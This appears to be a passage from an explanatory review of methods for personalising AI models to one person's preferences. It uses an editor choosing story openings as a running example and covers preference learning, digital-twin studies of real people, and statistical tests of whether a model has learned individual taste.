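| Plain statement over fresh scene | 50% | 74% |
| Plain statement over stale scene | 70% | 80% |
| Fresh scene over stale scene | 70% | 58% |

One choice has changed the model's forecasts for two pairs she did not see. The last change may be a mistake, because she might care about freshness as much as any editor but care about plainness more. She had to choose between the two features, so the model attributed her choice equally to both. Asking her to choose between a fresh scene and a stale one would give the model more evidence about freshness.

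Other methods replace the list of weights with something more flexible. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train one network to compress two to eight of a person's answers into a short string of numbers, with a margin of uncertainty, and another to score texts given those numbers. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO* (few-shot preference optimisation), put the person's past choices in the prompt and train a language model on many simulated users to make use of such choices.

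*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a successor from Alibaba, reads a few of a person's choices and describes what sort of person would make them. It then writes a weighted list of criteria for the request at hand and scores each answer against the list. Because it writes a new list for each request, it can score short answers higher when a user is driving and fuller ones higher when the same user is at home. The system repeats the process several times, averages the scores, and adds scores inferred from similar users.

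### Simulated users and real ones

Poddar and colleagues tested their method on two simulated users, one who always prefers the more helpful answer and one who always prefers the more honest one. The method predicted 76.4% of their choices, compared with 47.2% for a single reward model. With four simulated users and a smaller language model, the method predicted 61.5% and the single reward model 53.5%.

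A single reward model has almost no chance of doing well on the two-user test, because the test includes only pairs on which the two users disagree, so any fixed ranking is right about one and wrong about the other. The test also makes personalisation easy, because one informative answer is enough to tell two kinds of user apart, but real editors do not fall into two kinds. It is still a standard test, though. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) uses the same two- and four-user data, along with simulated people whose tastes are weighted sums of ten reward models, so the formula r(x) = w · f(x) is true of those people by design.

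Two of the 2025 studies recruited people. Shenfeld and colleagues had 28 volunteers make 30 choices each and used the first 15 to fit each volunteer's weights. In the last 15, the volunteers chose between GPT-4o's normal answer and one adjusted to those weights. They chose the adjusted answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%). Singh and colleagues ran a similar test with 50 people and 11 questions, and their personalised answers beat those of the unpersonalised base model 68% of the time.

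These results are encouraging, but neither comparison shows that the answers suited the particular person, because the adjustment might have produced answers that nearly everyone likes better. With simulated users, Singh and colleagues found that ordinary preference training, apparently without any examples from the user, beat the base model 72.4% of the time. A better control would be to give each volunteer an answer adjusted to somebody else. If those answers also won 67% of the time, the improvement would come from matching tastes that people share.

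Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, ran a control of this kind on recorded choices. They used two collections in which real people had compared chatbot answers, PRISM and Community Alignment. Their method divides each person's weights into an average that everyone shares and a personal deviation:

w = w̄ + δ

Setting every δ to zero shows how much the personal part contributes. For 200 annotators from Community Alignment, most of whom had made around 200 choices or more, it made no measurable difference. Accuracy on new pairs was about 67% with or without it, three points better than the general reward model used as the starting point, so the whole gain came from the shared part. A person's own weights predicted their choices no better than the weights of another annotator picked at random. For 60 new people, learning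 a personal deviation from 5 to 50 pairs never beat using the average, and with 5 pairs it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

An older method of the same type did worse because it memorised its training choices. It fitted 99.5% of them but predicted only 61% of new ones, fewer than the general reward model. Its developers had published higher figures, but Eldagla and colleagues report, citing correspondence, that a bug in the developers' data preparation had affected them.

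To check whether the method can detect personal taste at all, Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial personal preference to the PRISM data. Accuracy on new pairs rose from 54% to 83%, so the method can find a strong preference that takes the form it looks for. However, they added the preference directly to the numbers that represent each answer. Those numbers come from a reward model trained to score answers for people in general, which may have discarded details that matter only to some. They acknowledge that weaker or differently encoded preferences could still be present.

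There is some evidence that they are. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for readable features in Community Alignment and measured which ones divide people most. The most divisive, by a clear margin, was whether an answer uses paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most annotators favour lists, but the researchers estimate that 18% prefer paragraphs. They then gave each annotator a personal weight on this feature alone, pulled towards the average as in the editor's update. Fitting that weight to sixteen of a person's conversations improved the ranking of new answers by up to 1.1%. This small gain may have appeared because they estimated only one weight, on a feature already known to divide people, whereas Eldagla and colleagues usually estimated at least five weights.

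P-GenRM's results are more favourable to personalisation. On choices from users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, its accuracy was 59.8% with one past pair from the user, 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three. A fourth pair did not improve accuracy. On PRISM it reached between 65% and 68%. The rise from one pair to three suggests that the model was learning something about the user, since its information about people in general stayed the same. If so, a language model that reads the answers can extract information that a weighted sum of fixed features misses. The case would be much stronger if accuracy fell when the model was given another user's three pairs.

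| Method | Choices per person | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poddar and colleagues | 2 to 8 | Two simulated types | 76.4% accuracy, against 47.2% for one shared model |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 15 | 28 volunteers | 67% of wins over GPT-4o |
| Singh and colleagues | A few | 50 participants | 68% of wins over the base model |
| P-GenRM | 3 | Chatbot Arena users | 72.7% accuracy |
| Eldagla and colleagues | 5 to 50 | 60 annotators | No gain over the average weights |

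The available data make this hard to settle. The two collections of real choices in *One Adapts to Any* (2026) are typical. One has 1,287 people but only about six conversations each, which gives too few choices per person to reveal an unusual taste. The other has about 3,750 choices per person but only 40 people, too few to learn which tastes tend to occur together.

It is also unclear how far any of this applies to the editor. People comparing chatbot answers may mostly want the same things and be careless about the rest, in which case there is little personal taste to find. Ratings of abstract art reflected a great deal of personal taste. The editor's fifty choices could help to show where openings fall between these two cases. If weights fitted to her choices predict her new choices no better than weights fitted to a colleague's, the assistant should use the average.

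### What an edit reveals

The editor spends more of her day changing openings than choosing between them. Suppose the assistant drafts an opening that begins "Before dawn, a surveyor waded down Mill Street to read a gauge". She deletes "Before dawn" and moves the finding about the flood zone up to the second sentence.

Her edit includes a choice, since she evidently prefers her version to the draft, but it gives more information than the choice alone. The two versions differ in only two places, so there is little doubt about which differences mattered. The assistant had not offered her version as an option, so the edit can show a preference the assistant had not thought to test. She also kept the surveyor, which is evidence that she can accept a scene if the finding comes soon enough, though weak evidence because she may have been in a hurry.

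An edit doesn't show why she made it. She may have deleted "Before dawn" because it is a cliché, because the line was too long, or because the surveyor actually went at noon. Factual corrections are a particular problem because they look like any other edit but have nothing to do with taste.

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Ge Gao, Alexey Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that learns a user's preferences from their edits. After each edit, a language model writes a short description of a preference that would explain it, and the system stores the description with the document. When a new request arrives, the system finds the most similar past documents, combines their descriptions and adds the result to the prompt instead of retraining the model. The researchers measured how much editing the output still needed. On summaries and emails,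 it needed less than the output of the alternatives they tried.

The user in those experiments was GPT-4, with written preferences that varied by type of document. This is a useful test of whether the system notices context, but the preferences were already in words, as with other simulated users. If the editor changes a sentence for its rhythm, the system may record "prefers shorter sentences" and then apply that where a long sentence would be better. Keeping her edits as examples alongside the descriptions would preserve more of what she did.

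A demonstration is a text the person wrote from scratch. In *Show, Don't Tell*, also from 2024, Omar Shaikh, Michelle Lam and colleagues turn fewer than ten demonstrations into many more preference pairs. They assume the person prefers their own text to anything the model would write for the same task. The model writes several versions, the system marks the demonstration as better than each, and training on these pairs moves the model towards the person's way of writing. The improved model then writes new versions, and the process repeats. In tests, including a study with 16 people, the method worked better than either putting the demonstrations in a prompt or training the model to copy them.

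The assumption is often reasonable but not always true, since the editor might prefer one of the assistant's openings to her own. The model may also learn from the pairs how human prose differs from machine prose, which is mostly shared taste, before it learns anything particular to her. Giving the model another editor's demonstrations would again show how much of the gain comes from her own taste.

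Singh and colleagues object that relying on people's corrections is expensive and hard to do on a large scale. They are probably right about a company with millions of casual users. But the editor already corrects openings as part of her job, so collecting her edits takes no extra work from her. The work is in separating the edits she made for taste from those she made to fix facts or length.

A model does not have to pick one kind of evidence. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a robotics paper from 2022, describes the standard way to combine them:

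P(w | all evidence) ∝ P(w) × P(demonstrations | w) × P(corrections | w) × P(choices | w)

Each possible set of weights becomes more or less probable depending on how well it explains everything the person did. If the editor says yes to plain statements but keeps adding scenes to the assistant's drafts, weights that explain both will end up more probable than weights that explain only one. As with repeated questions, counting the same evidence twice makes the model overconfident. This can happen when she edits an opening and then approves the edited version.

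### Imitating a particular writer

A person's published writing is usually the largest collection of demonstrations available to a model. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon had writers with graduate training and several leading models write short passages in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Readers compared the passages without knowing who had written them. Expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations when the models worked from a prompt. When the researchers trained ChatGPT on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the model's passages for both quality and fidelity to the author's style.

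Training a model on more of the author's text reversed the experts' verdict, so a poor imitation from a prompt does not mean that language models can't learn a style. But these authors had each published whole books. *Catch Me If You Can? Not Yet*, another study from 2025, gave models a few samples from ordinary people. The models came fairly close to a person's style in news articles and emails but did much worse with blogs and forum posts, where people write more freely.

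Imitating how the editor writes also differs from predicting what she will choose. She may write long, scenic sentences in her own essays and cut them from everyone else's. A model trained on her essays would draft openings that sound like her but that she would reject. Her edits to other people's work are better evidence of her taste as an editor, even if her essays are far longer.

### Why choices do not settle what a person wants

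All these methods assume that people tend to choose what they prefer. This assumption is easy to overlook, and collecting more choices can't confirm it.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann treat behaviour as the product of what a person wants and how the person turns those wants into actions. An observer sees only the behaviour. A rational agent who wants something behaves exactly like an anti-rational agent who wants the opposite and always acts against its own wishes.

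The Bradley-Terry formula shows this in one line. Add a number β for how well the editor's choices serve her preferences, so that the probability of choosing B over A becomes

P(B preferred to A) = σ(β w · d)

where *d* is now the difference between B's features and A's. If β is 1 and her weight on plainness is 1.37, she will choose B over A 80% of the time. If β is −1 and her weight is −1.37, the two minus signs cancel and she will also choose B 80% of the time. In the first case she likes plain statements. In the second she likes scenes and reliably picks the wrong opening. She could make ten thousand choices without giving any evidence for one account over the other.

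Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't pick out the sensible explanation here by choosing the simplest, as scientists usually do when several explanations fit the same data. The absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one, because reversing both the goal and the way of pursuing it takes hardly any extra description. Another simple explanation is that the agent wants nothing and just tends to behave as it does.

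Every account that fits the editor's behaviour predicts the same choices, so which one is correct matters only when the assistant is supposed to improve on her choices, for example by catching one she will regret.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had made this point in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined an algorithm with unlimited computing power and complete data on what a person would do in any situation. To infer what the person wants, it would still need a model of human error. Treating errors as random noise is not enough, because people make systematic mistakes. A more accurate model of behaviour doesn't help either, since it reproduces those mistakes along with everything else. An assistant that predicted the editor perfectly would choose openings only as well as she does.

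Suppose she picks scenes more often late on Fridays. A model that knows the day can predict this, but her choices would be the same whether she wants something lighter at the end of the week or is tired and falls for an easy effect. If she wants something lighter, her preference depends on context, and the assistant should follow it. If she is tired, her choice is an error, and the assistant should perhaps ask her to look again on Monday.

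Nobody believes the editor is anti-rational, and Armstrong and Mindermann do not suggest otherwise, but they argue that the reason for ruling this out has to come from something other than her behaviour. It requires what they call a normative assumption, an assumption about what should count as a preference and what as a mistake. One such assumption is that people judge better when they are rested and have time. Earlier calculations in this reference relied on another, when they treated the answer she gives most often to a repeated question as her stable preference.

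A few modest assumptions rule out the extreme cases. For example, if the assistant assumes that the editor succeeds more often than she fails, β must be positive, which rules out the anti-rational account. That assumption doesn't resolve the Friday problem, which involves only a small share of her choices. For that, the assistant can look for richer evidence, such as the editor saying on Monday that she should never have run the surveyor, reversing her Friday choices whenever she sees them again, or editing them heavily before they go to print.

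The argument applies to this evidence too, because complaining and reversing a decision are also behaviour. Someone still has to assume that what she says on Monday reflects her wishes better than what she did on Friday. Most editors would accept that assumption about themselves, and the assistant can ask her whether she does. But the assistant should not extend the assumption to everything she reconsiders, because the earlier experiments on giving reasons suggest that a second, more deliberate look sometimes makes a judgment worse.

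## Predicting one person from interviews, surveys and self-descriptions

Suppose the editor moves to another magazine and has to leave her folder of choices behind. A new assistant could still interview her at length, give her a questionnaire or ask her to write a paragraph about what she likes. Researchers use such material to build digital twins of real people, then compare the twins' answers with the people's own.

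### Building a twin and scoring its answers

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each participant for about two hours. It followed a script that ran from childhood and work to views on current issues, and added its own follow-up questions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. They also took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

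To predict an answer, the researchers put the interview transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and up to four survey questions into the prompt and told the model to imitate the participant. Other twins received the participant's survey answers, minus the answer to the target question, or the interview and the survey together. The researchers dropped 27 GSS questions that nearly repeated an interview question, which left 150. They first built the twins with GPT-4o and later rebuilt them with Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September 2026. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for the newer twins.

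Toubia and colleagues used questionnaires instead of interviews. Over three sessions, their 2,058 participants answered 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and purchases. In a fourth session, they answered 88 of those questions again. The researchers put each person's answers in the prompt as plain text, but left out the 88 repeated questions, which came from 16 well-known experiments on biases in judgment and one set of buying decisions.

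The two teams score answers differently. Park and colleagues count a GSS answer as correct only if it matches exactly, while Toubia and colleagues give partial credit:

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6, or 83%. This partial credit makes high scores easy to get. If people's answers were spread evenly over the seven points, random answers would match exactly only 14% of the time but would score 62% on average with partial credit.

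Both teams also report normalised accuracy, which divides the twin's accuracy by the participants' retest consistency. A score of 1 means the twin matches participants' answers as well as the participants do when retested, though a good enough model could in principle score higher.

### How much of the score depends on personal data

A twin can be right about someone just because most people give the same answer. Park and colleagues measured how accurate predictions on the GSS would be if they relied only on the most common answers.

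| Basis for the prediction | GSS accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| A short paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone is right 59.3% of the time, and the participants' own consistency is about 20 points higher. Twins given the interview close half of that gap, and twins given both the interview and the survey close two thirds of it, reaching 72.8%. Most of that accuracy comes from the population's common answers, and about 13 points come from the person's data. Those 13 points are still a substantial gain because they come from answers on which people differ.

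Normalised scores hide this starting point. Dividing 59.3% by 79.5% gives 0.75, so a method that uses no information about the individual already scores three quarters as well as the person. The published scores have also changed between versions of the paper. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) cites the original figures, about 0.85 from interviews and 0.70 from demographics. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) cites a later version with 0.83 and 0.74. The current accuracies give 0.87 and 0.76. The interview's lead over demographics has therefore been 15, 9 and 11 points, and this lead is more useful than the interview scores themselves.

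Toubia and colleagues' twins scored 71.72%, compared with 81.72% for people answering the same questions again and 59.17% for random guessing. Dividing the twins' score by the retest score gives a normalised score of 0.88, about the same as for the interview twins. But the study had no twins built from demographics alone, and random guessing is a weak comparison for a model already trained on a lot of information about people in general.

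*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by many of the same researchers, supplied the missing comparisons. The researchers invited the participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job. They scored the twins with partial credit and measured correlation, which shows whether the twins reproduce the order of participants' scores on each question.

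| What the model had | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

The full twins beat random answers by 11.9 points, but the model gained 10.5 of those points without knowing anything about the person. Demographics added 1.2 points and the hundreds of other answers only 0.2, which could be chance.

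The personal data did improve the correlation. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen even if accuracy doesn't improve. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one, but only the full twins rank the two people correctly.

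A correlation of 0.20 is still weak. If answers followed a bell curve, twins with that correlation would rank two randomly chosen people correctly about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An assistant this accurate could barely tell whether the editor likes scenes more or less than a colleague does.

### Why personal data helped so unevenly

The two studies disagree partly because they score answers differently, and exact matching is more sensitive to individual differences than partial credit. But the correlations differ too. On GSS questions with ordered answers, the twins with interviews and surveys had an estimated correlation of 0.64 with the participants, whose own retest correlation was 0.76. The estimation method tends to give somewhat higher values than an ordinary correlation, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 0.64 and 0.20.

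A better explanation is how closely the personal data relate to the questions. When a twin with survey data predicts a GSS answer, it has the person's answers to other questions on the same topic. Park and colleagues estimate that participants state the answer to about one in ten GSS questions in their interviews and give grounds for inferring about four in ten more. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Peng and colleagues asked their twins about new situations, often only distantly related to anything in the questionnaires.

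Kinzinger and Hartmann's results fit this explanation. They built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a decades-long survey of households that was not designed for making twins. The panel has more than 900 answers per person from 2023 alone, on subjects such as work, family and spending. On 183 held-out questions, the twins' best accuracy was 78.8% with partial credit, and their best correlation was 0.59. Kinzinger and Hartmann used three openly available models, so a more powerful model does not explain the lead over Peng and colleagues' twins. The held-out questions came from the same panel, and answers within one panel probably predict each other fairly well.

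The most direct evidence comes from *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026), which varied the data given to digital twins before they predicted people's answers to a personality test. Twins given only the data closely related to personality did nearly as well as twins given all the available data, and occasionally better, while twins given only demographics did much worse.

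Relevance also explains why the short self-written paragraph helped so little on the GSS. The participants had described themselves as they might to a stranger, with details such as liking sport or being close to their families, which are little help in predicting confidence in Congress. If the editor wrote a similar paragraph, her assistant might learn that she loves hiking but not whether she would run the surveyor.

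### What twins recover and what they miss

Park and colleagues also compared agreement on different kinds of question, using a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Kind of question | Demographics | Interview | Survey answers | Both | Person two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and behaviour | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Descriptions of oneself | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
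| Political attitudes and votes | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Social and moral attitudes | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.62 |

Interviews are best for predicting facts about people and how they describe themselves, such as their health or social class. Survey answers predict attitudes better, probably because they record other attitudes. Taste seems closer to an attitude than to a fact, so an interview about the editor's life would be an indirect way to learn it. In Peng and colleagues' studies, correlations were also lower than average when a question asked for a positive or negative evaluation, which is what the editor gives when she judges an opening.

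The twins were least successful at predicting choices in five games with money at stake, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. Predicting the sample average for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and using people's own retest answers gave 0.21. Two hours of interview and a long survey therefore didn't improve the predictions. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them under particular incentives. For example, an editor may sincerely say that she never cares about length and still cut the longer opening when the page is full.

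Twins also tend not to reproduce people's mistakes and hesitations. In one of Toubia and colleagues' tasks, a vaccine with a 5% risk of death protects against a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. About 45% of the participants refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their twins did. When asked to estimate the number of African countries in the United Nations, nearly all the twins gave the correct number, 54, whatever misleading figure they had seen first. A twin of the editor might likewise choose the opening she could best defend instead of the one she would run. Peng and colleagues found that when one answer to a question was more socially acceptable, twins leaned towards it and their answers correlated less with the participants' answers.

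### Whether twins can replace some of the people

A company that wants to know what editors think might be able to question fewer of them and let digital twins answer for the rest. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* They used twins from Toubia and colleagues' data in 12 behavioural studies, then added a study of how Americans think the other political party sees them. They expected the added study to be easier because a person's own party matters directly to the answers.

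Twins can reproduce a group's average answer without predicting individuals' answers. If someone shuffled all the twins' answers among the participants, the average would stay the same, but each twin's answers would be useless for predicting its own person's. Twins that all answer one point too high get the average wrong but may still rank people correctly, and a small sample of real answers is enough to correct the shift.

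The number of people that twins can save therefore depends on the correlation *r* between twins and people. In the simplest case, with an unlimited supply of twin answers and a sample of real ones to correct them,

share of people saved = r²

A correlation of 0.20 would reduce the number of people a study needs by about 4%, and a correlation of 0.59 would reduce it by about 35%. Wang and colleagues found that twins often reproduced average effects but carried little information about who differed from the average. Newer models and richer personal data improved some of their measures but did not reliably reduce the number of people needed.

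A rough average may be enough for a publisher who only wants to know which of two openings most editors prefer. But the editor's assistant has to predict one person's preferences, which these twins did badly.

### Ranking jobs from a short description

The studies so far start from general data about a person's life or opinions. A description of the person's taste in the thing being predicted is shorter and more relevant. In *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs* (Rusak, Manning and Horton, 2025), 781 people on Prolific, a website for short paid tasks, wrote advice to a friend who would pick tasks for them. They then ranked 50 tasks that differed in pay, length and type of work, and could earn a bonus if their advice matched their ranking.

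Many of the descriptions contained firm rules. One participant avoided anything that needed a microphone or webcam, another wanted nothing longer than ten minutes, and a third refused tasks about animals after seeing upsetting material. A ranking would not reveal the last rule if the list had no tasks about animals.

A language model used each description to give every task a value between 0, for the person's least favourite task, and 1, for their favourite. For each task, the model estimated the probability *p* at which the person would be equally happy with that task for certain or with a gamble that gave their favourite with probability *p* and their least favourite otherwise. The task's value was *p*. For example, if someone would be equally happy with a survey about technology or a gamble with a 60% chance of their favourite, the survey had a value of 0.6. The model chose the least favourite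 task from the description, but the favourite came from the participant's own ranking, so the model had slightly more information than the description alone.

The researchers counted the pairs of tasks that the model and the participant ranked in opposite orders. They left out the favourite, which leaves 49 tasks and 1,176 pairs, so a random ranking would reverse about 588 pairs. The model's rankings reversed clearly fewer, and agreement was better for participants who had put more effort into their rankings (correlation −0.38 between the number of moves and the disagreement).

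The rankings were a poor standard. Sorting 50 tasks from a random order takes at least 39 moves on average, but the participants' final lists were only about 19 moves from their starting order. Most people had put their favourites at the top and left much of the rest in random order, which no model could predict. In a companion study, business students left a list of 31 course projects similarly unsorted, even though the ranking affected which project they would get.

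Rusak and colleagues therefore ran a second test. Two days later, 704 of the participants chose between up to three tasks without knowing the source of each. One came from a procedure that used the model's values, one from a procedure that used the participants' own rankings, and one from a simulated job market in which each person applied for a single task. When many people wanted the same tasks, participants tended to prefer the options from the first two procedures. When there was little competition, they favoured the task they had applied for, which was often their first choice.

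This is good evidence that a paragraph can produce useful matches, but it doesn't show whether the model's values are better or worse than the rankings, because the procedures for assigning tasks also differed. The comparison with random orders also doesn't control for the population prior. Most people presumably like short, well-paid tasks, so a model could beat a random order without using anything specific to the participant. Ranking each participant's tasks from someone else's description would show how much the participant's own description contributed.

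The participants had to write little, which is encouraging for the editor. However, a model can apply "no webcam" as written, but to apply "nothing that sounds stale" it also needs information about what sounds stale to her.

### Newer models or richer data

Park and colleagues' two sets of twins let us make the comparison in the editor's earlier table using evidence about real people. We can compare an older model with a newer one, and a little evidence with a lot.

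| | Demographics | Interview and survey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 56% | about 68% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.4% | 72.8% |

The richer data added about 12 points with either model, and the newer model added about 4 points with either kind of data. The newer model's advantage was only 0.2 points larger with the rich data than with demographics, which could be chance. In the editor's invented table, by contrast, the stronger model gained far more from her fifty choices than the weaker one did. So most of the newer model's improvement in this study seems to come from a better population prior or steadier answers, rather than better inferences about the individual.

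Even the 4 points may overstate the difference. GPT-4o with demographics did worse than giving everyone the most common answer, so part of the newer model's improvement only brought it up to that level. GPT-4o's answers also varied more from one run to the next. After correcting for this and for the participants' own inconsistency, Park and colleagues found no detectable difference between the two models on the GSS. They had also prompted GPT-4o differently, with extra notes in the style of a psychologist, an economist and other experts, so the comparison changed both the model and the prompt.

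The other studies give little reason to expect newer models alone to predict people better. Peng and colleagues tried several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did better overall than GPT-4.1. The models that Zhang and Ma tested on Toubia and colleagues' tasks scored between 67.8% and 72.0%, about the same as the original twins. But one of them, DeepSeek V4-Flash, reproduced 11 of the 16 experimental effects, more than any other model they tested. Greater capability may help more when the evidence is hard to find, as it was in the app records, than when someone has already asked the person suitable questions.

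More data also helps less and less once the relevant facts are included. When Park and colleagues removed 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, which kept about three quarters of the interview's advantage over demographics. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered accuracy by less than one point. For taste in prose, a summary could lose more, because how the editor phrases her answers may be evidence of what she likes. Kinzinger and Hartmann got better accuracy from the original questions and answers than from a written summary of the person, and found that the last quarter of their data added little.

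Training on other participants' data helped more than changing the model did. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller open model, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the GSS questions it would have to predict. Its accuracy on new people rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, higher than Claude Opus 5.5 reached without such training. With demographics alone, the trained model reached only 62.2%, so it needed both the person's own data and examples linking such data to answers. An ordinary statistical method without a language model reached 72.6% from survey answers and demographics after similar training. To do the same for openings, a developer would need many editors to answer questions about their taste and then judge the same openings. Without such data, the new assistant would probably learn more from twenty minutes of questions about openings than from two hours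 of questions about the editor's life.

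## Checking whether the model has learned the person's taste or something else

Suppose the new assistant has asked the editor its questions and now predicts 68% of her choices between openings. That is better than guessing, but it doesn't show that the assistant has learned her taste. It may only have learned what most editors like, or that she tends to pick the shorter opening. Any of these could produce the same score, so we need to test the assistant on comparisons where they would lead to different predictions.

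### Collecting the test pairs

The test should use judgments from new contexts that played no part in building the assistant. If the assistant learned from openings by four writers about floods and housing, the test needs other writers and other subjects. Otherwise a rule such as "she likes this writer" could be mistaken for the editor's taste. She should also choose before she sees any prediction.

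A model may also be relying on easy cues such as grammar, accuracy or length. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on 1,800 pairs of creative texts in which both texts were grammatical, accurate and similar in length.

Standard reward models scored close to chance on them, apparently because they had learned to detect errors more than to recognise what readers like. If the editor's test compares clean drafts with sloppy ones, any model that detects errors will seem to have learned her taste.

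### Comparing the personal model with a general one

The general model learns from many editors' choices but has no data on this editor. Suppose both models predict this editor's choices on the same 200 pairs, and the personal model gets 136 right (68%) while the general model gets 124 right (62%).

| | General model right | General model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Personal model right | 106 | 30 |
| Personal model wrong | 18 | 46 |

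The 152 pairs on which both models are right or both are wrong cannot show which is better. That leaves 48 pairs, of which 30 favour the personal model and 18 the general one. McNemar's test, the usual method for paired results, divides the difference by the square root of the total:

z = (30 − 18) / √(30 + 18) ≈ 1.7

The conventional threshold for z is 1.96. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time, so the six-point lead could be luck. With the same proportions on 400 pairs, the split is 60 to 36 and z is 24 / √96, or about 2.4. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 2% of the time.

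Even a test of 400 pairs will detect the difference only about 70% of the time if the personal model really is six points better and the two models keep disagreeing at this rate. Raising that to 80% takes about 520 pairs, or nearly an hour and a half of the editor's time at ten seconds each. Fewer pairs would be enough if the models rarely disagreed. If they disagreed on only 14 of 200 pairs and the personal model was right on 13 of those, it would also lead by six points, but z would be 3.2.

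For a fair comparison, the general model also has to be trained without personal data. Deleting the personal data from the personal model's prompt can overstate the benefit, because a model that has learned to rely on such data may do badly without it. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using a model that assigned news articles to one of 15 categories based partly on six of the same user's earlier articles. Deleting those articles at test time lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points. A model trained without any history was only 2.3 points less accurate than the personal one, so the deletion test made the benefit look about twice as large.

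### Swapping in another person's data

In a swap test, the model receives another person's data and predicts the original person's choices. If its accuracy stays the same, whatever it gained from the original person's data was not specific to them. A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, as Romanova and colleagues' results show.

| History given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
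| Assembled from other users, with matching categories | 78.4% |
| None, in a model trained without history | 77.1% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

Replacing the user's history with a random user's lowered the model's score by about 10 points. This is weaker evidence of personalisation than it seems, because most of the drop came from harm done by the wrong history. The model did far worse with that history than with none. The random user had usually written about other topics, and when Romanova and colleagues supplied only the category labels of the earlier articles, the swap still caused a drop 86% as large. Histories pieced together from several strangers, with similar text and the same categories, did almost as well as the user's own.

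For users whose data the model had not seen in training, using their own history beat using a similar user's by 0.65 points, with an interval from −1.1 to 2.2. Sorting news depends little on taste, so these figures don't predict how an assistant would do with openings. But they do show that swapping in a random person's history can greatly exaggerate how much a model has learned about an individual.

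In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use a finer swap, replacing one record at a time with a record from another user. They match the two records on what was known before either user acted, such as the task and its content. They also give a set of records credit for being personal only if using the whole set gives better results than using no records. Otherwise, harmful records could look personal merely because their replacements did more harm.

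In the editor's case, a colleague can judge the same fifty pairs the assistant learned from, so the swap changes only the choices. If the two agree on 66% of pairs, as in the earlier example, about 17 of the fifty choices will change. If the assistant still predicts 67% of the editor's choices after the swap, nearly all its lead over the general model comes from something the two editors share. If its accuracy falls to 62%, the lead depends on her own choices. Repeating the swap with several colleagues is better, since one may happen to have taste very similar to hers.

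A swap test can also change the profile shown to whoever judges the outputs. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator that could not see the user's profile preferred the unpersonalised answer in 62.5% of comparisons. With the true profile, the figure fell to 54.8%. Replacing the true profile with a scrambled one removed only 57% of that drop, so some of the apparent benefit came from having any profile at all.

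### Scoring the pairs on which she departs from the group

An overall score can hide complete failure on unusual choices. If the general model always predicts what most editors would choose, then this editor agrees with the majority on the 124 pairs the model gets right and disagrees on the other 76. In the table of paired results, the personal model is right on 106 of the 124 (85%) and 30 of the 76 (39%).

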